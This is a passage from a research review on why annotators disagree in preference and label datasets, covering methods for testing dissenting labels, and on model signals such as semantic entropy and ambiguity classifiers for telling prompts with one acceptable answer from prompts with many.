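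People's ties seem to be more informative. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, and 21.1% among closely matched ones. Users call ties more often when there is less to distinguish, although averages over models can't show whether a user chose any particular tie carefully or lazily.

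An answer can be worse than another and still be acceptable. The 78.5% result is a good reason to keep asking for comparisons, but a developer can ask annotators first which answers are acceptable and then which of those they prefer. An annotator who prefers coffee can then say so without marking tea as wrong. The second question should add little time, since the annotator has already read the answers.

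Inferring ties afterwards from ordinary preference labels is a weak substitute. *PLC-DPO* (2026) modifies DPO so that training can treat a pair as a tie, and its advantage over ordinary DPO grew as the researchers replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally scored answers. But on the human judgments in MultiPref, it assigned an average tie probability of 8.1% to pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 9.0% to pairs on which they diverged, and only 10.0% to pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

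## Testing whether a dissenting label is a mistake

Developers often work with preference data that someone else collected, so they can't add a tie button or ask for every acceptable answer. If three annotators preferred one answer and a fourth preferred the other, the developer has to decide what to do with the fourth label. Researchers have tested such labels by asking annotators for their reasons, repeating the question, giving annotators more information or having them discuss the question, and consulting experts. Which test is worth paying for depends on what the annotators disagree about.

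### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied this in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They excluded disagreements in which no annotator had a strong preference, which left the 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs mentioned earlier. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement in four classes.

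| Class | Cause | Example of a disputed pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 356 or 53 words on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two layouts for a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
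| Style | Complexity | Two accounts of Schrödinger's cat, for different readers | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | Two ways to reject the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
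| Errors | Mistakes, fabrications and broken output | A wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset because a disagreement can have several causes. Length contributed to about two in five disagreements. Two of the refusal causes appeared only in MultiPref, so the mix of causes depends on the dataset's prompts.

Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would find the same causes. Cohen's kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. They agreed well above chance about why people disagreed, but far from perfectly.

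The last row of the table counts errors in the answers, not errors by annotators, so the coding can't show how many disagreements come from annotation error. Xu and colleagues nevertheless cite these results as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of them. If an annotator clicks the wrong button while comparing two necklace answers, the pair would still count as a dispute about length. Conversely, an annotator who notices a factual slip in one answer may reasonably prefer that answer because the other is worse.

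In the number theory example, one answer recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and doesn't solve the user's problem. An annotator who doesn't know this may choose that answer for its clear layout. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, separates causes that lie in the data, the task and the annotators, and includes both preferences and errors in the last group. Reading the answers reveals little about the causes in that group, so someone has to go back to the annotators.

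### Asking for reasons, then asking whether they still hold

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built around this idea. Its 500 items come from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. They could choose several labels per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, 1,933 in total.

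At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still supports their own explanation for it.

In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives no maximum price. One chose "entailment", but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the explanation for it. The fourth chose "contradiction" because the first sentence mentions cents and not $5, and later rejected that explanation too, although two of the other three accepted it. The rule counts both "entailment" and "contradiction" as errors, so a label can fail the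 test even when most of the other annotators accept the explanation for it.

When annotators reviewed their own explanations, they still supported 89% of them. Of the 878 different labels the items had received, 129 (15%) turned out to be errors. Removing them raised agreement from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. A good deal of the variation therefore remained after the review. The 15% isn't a general error rate, because the items came from sentences on which people had already disagreed.

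Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a version in which at least two of the other three annotators had to accept an explanation. Agreement rose to 0.69 and the average fell to 1.28 labels per item. Some of the additional labels this version removed may be minority readings. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed at least one of the two tests, 92 failed only because too few of the other annotators accepted them.

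Some of the surviving disagreement probably reflects how each person uses the labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that any two of these annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.31 to 0.41) and used the three labels in different proportions. Chew and colleagues fitted their measurement model to the same data and found evidence of item difficulty, stable differences between annotators and temporary lapses. An annotator with an unusually strict idea of entailment may well defend it a month later.

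Developers would save a lot of work if a program could find the errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the errors at the top, and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Basis for the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5's judgment of the explanations | 17.6 | 21 |
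| Metadata Archaeology (learns from known errors) | 17.7 | 18 |
| Datamaps (flags labels that a small model finds improbable during training) | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 32.5 | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| How often the other annotators approved its explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

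The best single method still put 53 valid labels in its top 100 and found only 37% of the errors. Using the four annotators' label counts and breaking ties with Datamaps raised the average precision to 50.4. Deleting the top 100 labels from any of these rankings would have removed more valid labels than errors, though a current model might do much better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

For the GPT models and the methods based on human votes, no more than 11 of the top 100 labels were valid labels from items with a single plausible answer. Nearly all their false alarms were on items with more than one valid label. These methods can find unusual items, but they often flag legitimate variation as error.

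### Asking the same question again

A developer can check a label by asking the same annotator the question again, which requires no written explanation. This shows whether that annotator would repeat the label, while the repeat estimator described earlier measures persistent disagreement on a prompt or a category. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, and for near-repeats in PluriHarms. They matched similar items that the same person had scored and called a match inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 20% of 683 matches in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

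PRISM's 20% figure depends heavily on which matches are counted. In a robustness check with 43,933 matches, 55% were inconsistent. Many of the differences may also be justified. Of the 136 inconsistent matches behind the 20% figure, 71 involved different replies, so the annotator may have given the better reply a higher score.

In 44 cases the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, and the same person's scores still differed by between 15 and 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand:

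- In 25 cases, they judged that the annotator had no real preference. One annotator gave a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache 89 points and later 15.
- In 14 cases, they judged that the annotator had made up a preference on the spot. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
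- In four cases, the annotator seemed confused or inattentive, for example when giving 47 points to a reply that only repeated the prompt.
- In one case, the annotator seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

These cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for having different scores. They also chose each item's category partly by what kind of exchange it was and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. All 18 greetings and similar pleasantries ended up under "no real preference" and none of the moral or subjective items did, but the sorting criteria made that result likely. Someone who scored a moral answer carelessly could easily be counted as having made up a preference.

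PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers used three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. Ratings from the same person differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator rated one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators on average rated one of the reactor prompts 15 points more harmful than the other, so they may have seen a difference in meaning. In each of the other two pairs, the average ratings differed by about a point or less.

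The finding that removing inconsistent annotators changes 18.6% of majority harm verdicts is based on another measure of consistency. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers compared the spread of ratings across different prompts with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who rates every prompt about animal cruelty near 100 looks more consistent than someone who gives a mild prompt 20 and a graphic one 95, even though the second person may have read more carefully. This could help explain why the "consistent" annotators gave harsher ratings.

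The researchers then drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Verdicts changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts might change with any half of the annotators, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many. The result is a good reason to distrust verdicts from five people, but it doesn't show that the original verdicts were wrong.

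Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in how consistently people labeled, so developers cannot avoid inconsistency by hiring different people. They have to measure it during the work.

Nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave the question open. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports substantial gains on all its benchmarks from carefully curated preference data, but the curation involved verifying labels under clear guidelines rather than filtering out inconsistent annotators. Even its trained annotators found some pairs too ambiguous or subjective to judge with confidence.

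### Adding context or discussion

An annotator may dissent because some information is missing, or because they understand the task differently. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to separate these cases by asking each annotator for a range of acceptable ratings. A wide range suggests the annotator finds the item ambiguous. Narrow ranges in different places suggest the annotators disagree even though each is fairly sure.

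An item's ambiguity score is the average width of its ranges. Its disagreement score depends on how much the ranges overlap compared with chance. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, one annotator accepts ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 and another accepts 0.3 to 0.7. Half of the first range lies inside the second. A randomly placed range as wide as the second would cover 40% of the first on average, so the two annotators agree slightly more than chance would predict.

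The experiment used 50 word pairs, rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, rated for toxicity. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the items without help, with context, or with extra guidelines. The context was an example sentence for each word or the comment that a Wikipedia comment was replying to. Other workers had written the guidelines after discussing their differing ratings in groups of two or three.

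On the most ambiguous tenth of the items, context reduced ambiguity by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. On the most disputed tenth, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments. A tenth is only five items per task, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme when new people rate the same items. This tendency probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, because the scores didn't fall significantly when new people rated the ambiguous items with guidelines or the disputed items with context.

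Neither guidelines nor context worked well as a general remedy. Chen and Zhang found no significant effect when they applied the guidelines to all the items. Context reduced ambiguity overall, but average disagreement rose by 2.1% and 3.5%, which was not significant by their standard. In a simulation that applied each only to the items that seemed to need it, both averages fell, but not significantly.

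If a dissenter changes their rating after seeing the context, missing information is a likely explanation for the dissent. But context can also reveal real ambiguity. For example, the pair "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous after annotators saw a sentence about the bank of a river.

Agreement after a discussion is harder to interpret. One of the new guidelines was "Antonyms (light/dark, good/evil) are similar." Annotators who follow it will agree about light and dark, but only because they now share a convention. Those who had rated the words as dissimilar hadn't made a mistake. A developer who counts every label that changes after discussion as an error would therefore include labels that changed only because annotators adopted a new rule.

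### Asking experts

In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair, so the two groups can be compared directly. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and the crowd workers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and the rest of the differences involved ties. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

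With only two people in each group, opposite verdicts can arise by chance. Suppose the experts and the crowd workers came from one population in which 82% prefer A and 18% prefer B. When both groups were unanimous, they would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. With a 70/30 split, they would do so about 26% of the time. The 9.2% therefore doesn't show that the experts knew something the crowd workers didn't. Randomly regrouping each pair's four annotators and repeating the comparison would be a fairer test.

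The experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all MultiPref pairs. To compare the groups on the whole dataset, a developer needs a rule for handling these split votes. Depending on the rule, the share of pairs on which the groups pick opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%.

These differences had little effect on averages. Expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of MultiPref's six models, although Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change places in a ranking of ten. Jha suggests, but did not test, that the differences may matter more for a reward model, because it learns from individual pairs. Using a language model to settle disagreements isn't neutral, since the three that Jha tested matched the crowd majority between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points more often than the expert majority.

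Expert votes are most useful when a dispute depends on specialist knowledge. A mathematician can explain why the sieve of Eratosthenes is the wrong method, and anyone can check the explanation. Expertise helps little in deciding whether a gift recommendation should have 53 words or 356.

### Mistakes that people repeat

Checking whether annotators repeat their labels can distinguish settled views from noise, but it can't show whether those views are true. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with two annotators who check the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One has medical knowledge and marks it true both times. The other is just as consistent but wrongly marks it false both times.

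These are the patterns a developer could expect from four kinds of dissent:

| Reason for the label | Same question again | Own explanation, a month later | Check against evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong click or lapse of attention | The label usually changes | The annotator usually rejects it | May contradict the label |
| No real preference | The label changes about half the time | Could go either way | Usually nothing to check |
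| Sincere false belief | The label stays the same | The annotator still supports it | Contradicts the belief |
| Settled taste or value | The label stays the same | The annotator still supports it | Doesn't settle the matter |

The last two rows differ only in the final column. Repeating the question more often or waiting longer before asking about the explanation doesn't help distinguish them.

Suppose 30 of 100 annotators say that Colombia is the largest Spanish-speaking country. Six of them clicked that answer by accident and 24 believe it. If the developer asks everyone again and removes those who change their answer, the 24 remain among 94 annotators, so the share of false labels falls only from 30% to 26%. The remaining false labels also look more trustworthy, because the annotators who gave them have answered the same way twice.

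The majority can also hold a misconception, in which case the dissenting label is correct. If most annotators don't know what the sieve of Eratosthenes does, the one who does will be outvoted, and repeating the labeling or counting approvals won't reveal the mistake. Developers should therefore apply every test to the majority's labels too, because testing only the dissenters' labels can't uncover the majority's errors.

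The VariErr rule depends on whether the annotator still supports their explanation, but a developer can also check the explanation itself. If an annotator explains a vote for Colombia by saying "Colombia has more people", the developer can look that up, which wouldn't be possible with the vote alone. An explanation such as "I like shorter answers" contains nothing to look up, which suggests that the dispute is about taste.

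### Working through one disputed pair

Take the MultiPref prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer says physical discipline isn't acceptable, and the other lists methods. Suppose three annotators prefer the first answer and one prefers the list.

The quickest step is to read both answers and check their facts, which takes one person a few minutes. If any of the list's advice would injure an animal, the list falls outside the acceptable set, and the label favouring it is an error whatever the annotator's reason. If the advice is only a light tap and a firm hold on the collar, the check doesn't settle whether the label is an error.

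Next, the developer can show the pair to all four annotators again. Ghafouri and colleagues advise putting at least 20 other items between the two showings and using a different session if possible. At 50 cents per judgment, the rate they assume in a cost example, this costs $2. If the dissenter chooses the list again but one of the other three switches to it, the majority looks less secure. The dissenter's second vote is only weak evidence of a settled view, because someone without a preference would repeat their first choice half the time.

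The third step is to ask for reasons and return to them later. At the pace of the VariErr annotators, four people need a total of about 20 minutes for both rounds, or $5 at $15 an hour. Suppose the dissenter writes, "The other answer lectures me, and a light tap does a dog no harm." The complaint about lecturing concerns what counts as helpful, and the developer can address it in the instructions. The claim about dogs is factual, so the developer can check it against research or with a vet. If the evidence contradicts the claim and the dissenter withdraws the label, the label was an error. If the dissenter accepts the evidence but still thinks a model should give people the information they ask for, the label reflects a view about how models should behave.

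A discussion between two or three people costs more, about $4 to $6 per item at the rates Chen and Zhang paid, and five new ratings under the resulting guideline add $2.50. A guideline such as "prefer answers that correct a harmful assumption" might well bring the votes together, but the agreement would come from a new rule. The expense makes sense mainly when the same dispute affects many prompts.

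Repeating the question and collecting reasons for every disputed pair in MultiPref, around 4,100 of them, would cost about $29,000 in pay alone. A developer could check the facts on every disputed pair and use the other steps only on a sample from each kind of dispute. For the pet question, if the annotators still disagree about what a model should say once the facts are clear, further testing won't show which label to use, and the developer has to choose a policy.

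## Using a model's own behaviour to recognise the kind of prompt

Going back to the annotators costs about $7 a pair, so a developer can't do it for every prompt in a large dataset. A cheap automatic signal of whether a prompt has one acceptable answer or many would help the developer decide which prompts to spend money on. Researchers have tried reward-model scores, the variety in a model's answers, the model's own classification of the prompt, and predictions of whether people will disagree.

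### Score gaps and judges' verdicts

If two answers are equally acceptable, a reward model ought to give them similar scores, so a small gap might mark a pair on which preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 500 held-out pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured the result by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, even when they were trained on every annotator's label. (Reward models built to predict disagreement do better, and a later section covers them.)

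Model judges have much the same problem. The table shows the winning probabilities from reward models trained on majority labels alongside how often a judge named a winner instead of calling a tie.

| What the annotators did | Reward model, MultiPref | Reward model, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.75 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
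| Disagreed | 0.80 | 0.72 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.73 | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Mostly called a tie | 0.66 | 0.67 | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The last row shows that both signals respond when most people find two answers equal. But they barely distinguish a pair that divides people from a clear win. On HelpSteer2, the judge was somewhat less decisive about contested pairs, though the difference disappeared on the pairs with the sharpest disagreement.

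A small gap between two scores is also ambiguous, because both answers could be good or both could be bad. The absolute level of the scores doesn't distinguish these cases, since Bradley–Terry training fixes only the gap.

When people disagree, a judge's choice can reflect a bias towards one way of responding. On contested pairs in which one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4%. Between two refusals, it usually favoured one that recommended professional help, and it rejected flat statements of inability 70.7% of the time. On underspecified prompts, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94.

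Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Among the 50 prompts they predicted to be most divisive, for 21 the choice was between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Answers that asked a clarifying question lost in five cases out of six. If a developer kept only the pairs where a judge clearly prefers one answer, believing that these have one right answer, the model would learn that refusing or asking a question is a mistake.

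Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts and compared the averages with scores from six reward models and four judges. The scores followed the human averages less closely among answers of similar quality, and among answers that divided the raters. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when answers have nearly the same average rating, chance variation among the 25 raters accounts for more of the small differences between them. Testing how well a second group of people predicts the first group's averages would show how much of the drop comes from the models.

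### How much the answers vary

A developer can also ask a model the same question many times. The usual measure of variety is semantic entropy, which groups answers with the same meaning and then calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all the answers mean the same thing, the result is zero. If ten samples all differ, it is about 2.3.

Suppose a model answers "Name one Spanish-speaking country" ten times, saying Mexico four times, Peru three times and Spain three times. Now suppose it can't recall who first isolated cardiolipin, and gives three names in the same proportions. The entropy of the answers is 1.09 in both cases, although every answer to the first question is right and at least six of the ten answers to the second are wrong.

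Low variety is just as hard to interpret. A model may repeat an answer because it is the only right one, or because training has narrowed the model to one of many acceptable answers (mode collapse).

| | One acceptable answer | Many acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| **High spread** | Ignorance: several different names for the scientist who first isolated cardiolipin | Freedom: Mexico, Peru and Spain as examples of Spanish-speaking countries |
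| **Low spread** | Knowledge, or a confident mistake: "Poland" every time for Marie Curie's country of birth | Mode collapse: "time is a river" in most metaphors about time |

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 measures of uncertainty identified wrong answers from five models. The researchers used 539 matched sets of three questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, a second accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and a third lacks a detail needed to answer it. On their scale, 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several right answers. Asking the models to state their own confidence scored 0.611 on the former and 0.262 on the latter.

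Arithmetic explains part of the fall. A model that divides its probability evenly among $N$ correct answers assigns each $1/N$, and a measure based on that probability gives an uncertainty of $\ln N$. This is 0.69 for the two factions and 3.0 for twenty Spanish-speaking countries, even though the model can't go wrong on either question.

The models failed in the opposite way on the third kind of question. They almost never asked for the missing detail. They picked one reading and answered it, with less measured uncertainty than on their wrong answers. A prompt with several readings can therefore end up in the bottom row of the table. *MAQA* (2024), whose dataset Goloburda and colleagues used to build their questions, had already reported that uncertainty measures got much worse at finding errors when a clear question had several answers, but were less affected when the question was ambiguous.

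Training a model on the spread of sampled answers can teach it to mistake legitimate variation for error. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, rescaled this spread into a probability of error and trained a model to state that probability. On trivia and search questions, the average gap between stated and actual error rates fell from 42 percentage points to 7. But they calibrated and tested the method on datasets that treat each question as having one right answer. The same training on "name one" questions could teach a model to express doubt about answers that are all correct.

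### When every answer is the same

In the bottom row, a developer first has to distinguish knowledge from confident mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92.

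Comparing different models also helps. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, in the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, different models disagreed more when the answer was wrong. Such disagreement can reveal one model's mistakes, but not a misconception that all the models share.

Mode collapse is harder to detect this way, because different models often prefer the same answers. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average embedding similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

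Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those numbers overstate how much ideas repeat. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt still have a similarity above 0.8. Answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so a developer who used 0.8 as the cutoff would mistake some variety for repetition.

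Agreement among models can wrongly suggest that a prompt has one right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues took 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a model label what each one compared time to. In 80.5% of them, it was a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so agreement is probably lower for metaphors in general.

### Describing the options instead of sampling them

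If a model's samples don't show the alternatives, a developer can ask the model to list them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the 70% option every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. But it correctly wrote down the 70/30 distribution when asked to do so in a single reply.

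Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. On some tasks, the model's raw score for its top option was 14 points above the next one. To produce a 70/30 split, that gap would have to shrink to 0.85, which would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

The failure gets worse with post-training. Jang and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move between options to match the target. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every training stage, the average rose from 0.24 before post-training to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after training with verifiable rewards. Developers with access to the base model could sample from it instead, but this is only a partial fix because the base models of three other families also failed on the targets with five options.

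A model can reproduce a distribution stated in the prompt by doing little more than copying. A better test used 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys. The researchers first had GPT-4o answer each question in the role of 100 different people, and the combined answers missed the real distribution by 0.46. When they asked the model directly for the distribution, the error fell to 0.22, which means more than a fifth of the probability was still in the wrong place.

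The wording of the request matters. A model that accurately describes how people answer a question about the largest Spanish-speaking country should report that some say Colombia. The developer instead needs a list of acceptable answers, and Jang and colleagues didn't test whether models can supply one.

### Separating ignorance from openness

One of several methods for identifying why answers vary is to look at how they relate to each other. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) notes that answers with different meanings may still be compatible, or one may imply another, while semantic entropy counts them all as separate. "Mexico" and "Peru" can both be right as examples of Spanish-speaking countries, but only one person can have been the first to isolate cardiolipin. A compatibility check could therefore distinguish the two cells in the top row. It wouldn't catch a false example such as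 "Brazil", because that answer doesn't contradict "Peru".

Another approach counts interpretations of the question. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, have a model write possible clarifications, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. For "When did the series The Office end?", the clarifications would include the American and British versions. The method doesn't need answers, which can misrepresent how ambiguous a question is. A model that knows only the American date may give it for both versions, hiding the ambiguity, and a model that is unsure of the date may give several for one version, exaggerating it.

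Across three benchmarks, the best version detected ambiguous prompts with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that also generate answers, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The gain is small and the score is still modest. Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude clear questions with several valid answers. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has only one reading, so a perfect detector of this kind would give it the same score as a question about Marie Curie's birthplace, which has only one valid answer.

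A third approach uses the model's internal activations. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this on AmbigQA, in which people marked some questions as ambiguous. One example is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", for which the accepted answers are "anagram" and "dyslexia". In Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54, while classifiers trained on the activations reached 0.71 and 0.73.

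The advantage of using activations nearly vanished on the other two datasets. On TriviaQA, activations gave at most 0.56, the same as semantic entropy. On a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, they gave at most 0.60, against 0.59 for counting the different answers. This may be partly because a model wrote the TriviaQA labels and the third dataset had only 234 training questions. But a developer can't assume that a classifier trained on one kind of open question will recognise another.

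### Asking the model to classify the prompt

The simplest method is to ask a model which kind of prompt it has received. Jiang and colleagues built their dataset this way, using GPT-4o to sort real user queries into 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed ones. People then checked the 100 open-ended prompts used in the main tests.

People mostly agree on such categories when the prompts are clean. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), where the eight-category scheme comes from, two researchers independently sorted the prompts whose source didn't determine their category. They disagreed on 11, and six more didn't fit the scheme because of missing information or language. Small models often chose the wrong category.

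Capable models also have trouble when the cases are less clear. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to sort rules into those that a fixed procedure can check ("logs are retained for twenty-four months") and those that require judgment ("the disclosure is adequate"). The models labelled 832 conditions from six sources, including the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, an American financial regulator. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99, but the kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the legal and regulatory text.

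The models were confident but disagreed. Of the 231 conditions in that text, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 145 checkable and GPT-4o labelled 41. But on rules written for a working AI agent, GPT-4o wrongly labelled 71% of the judgment conditions checkable, more than any of the other three models, so a developer couldn't simply choose it as the cautious one. When a template rephrased a borderline condition without changing its meaning, GPT-4o reversed its label 44% of the time and Claude Opus 33%, compared with 7% and 5% on control conditions.

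More detailed instructions made the models agree more but didn't make them more accurate. A rubric with a decision procedure and worked examples raised the kappas on regulatory text to between 0.55 and 0.69, while the panel's accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 88.8% without the extra instructions. Most of the reference labels on real rules came from a language model, so the accuracy figures are less certain, but the disagreement and the reversals don't depend on those labels.

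The distinction Rhodes studied differs from the one between prompts with one acceptable answer and prompts with many. Whether a disclosure is adequate may have one right answer that takes judgment to find, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers that a program can check against a list. The results are therefore indirect evidence, but they still give a developer reason to expect the same difficulty with prompts such as "Who invented the radio?", which are neither clearly closed nor clearly open.

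### Predicting whether people will disagree

With some labelled data, a developer can train a classifier to predict when annotators will disagree. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) did this in *Will Annotators Disagree?* for arguments that appeal to human values. For example, one annotator connected the argument that a multi-party political system would bring in new ideas with universalism, and another connected it with achievement and personal security.

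The researchers compared two ways to detect disagreement. One predicts the labels that each of four annotators would give and checks whether they differ, while the other predicts disagreement directly. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that get flagged. Predicting the annotators separately scored 0.25 to 0.36, worse than random flagging at 0.51, while direct prediction scored 0.65 to 0.80. The comparison wasn't quite even, since only the direct method trained on data that the researchers had balanced with paraphrases. Still, developers who want to know where people disagree seem better off training a model to predict disagreement than simulating each person.

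Predicting disagreement well does little to explain its cause. The classifier counted an argument as disputed if even one of the four annotators differed. If each annotator independently mislabels 5% of arguments, about 19% of arguments with an obvious label would count as disputed. A classifier trained on such data may learn where people make mistakes as well as where they hold different views.

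Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, make this objection about natural language inference. Most readers see a contradiction between a sentence stating that John likes Mary and one stating that he doesn't know her, but someone who imagines Mary as a celebrity may not. Disagreement could also come from unclear instructions, or from an annotator who judges by how many words the sentences share. Jayaweera and Dorr found no established method for separating these causes and point out that most detectors learn from all of them at once. They propose detecting ambiguity in the text first, but little data is labelled for that purpose.

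### Which signals work together

The best-supported combination adds an estimate of ambiguity to the spread of answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones, and mixed their outputs:

$$\hat c = (1-\hat a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + \hat a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. Using $\hat a$ raised semantic entropy's score for predicting errors in Qwen3-14B's answers on AmbigQA from 0.421 to 0.513, on the same scale that Goloburda and colleagues used. The gain was much smaller, from 0.555 to 0.571, when the predictor already had six measures of uncertainty.

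A related version adjusts the predicted error directly. For "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", where both 256 and 21 are accepted, semantic entropy alone predicted a 73.8% chance of error, while the adjusted prediction was close to zero. But the estimated probability of ambiguity was only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

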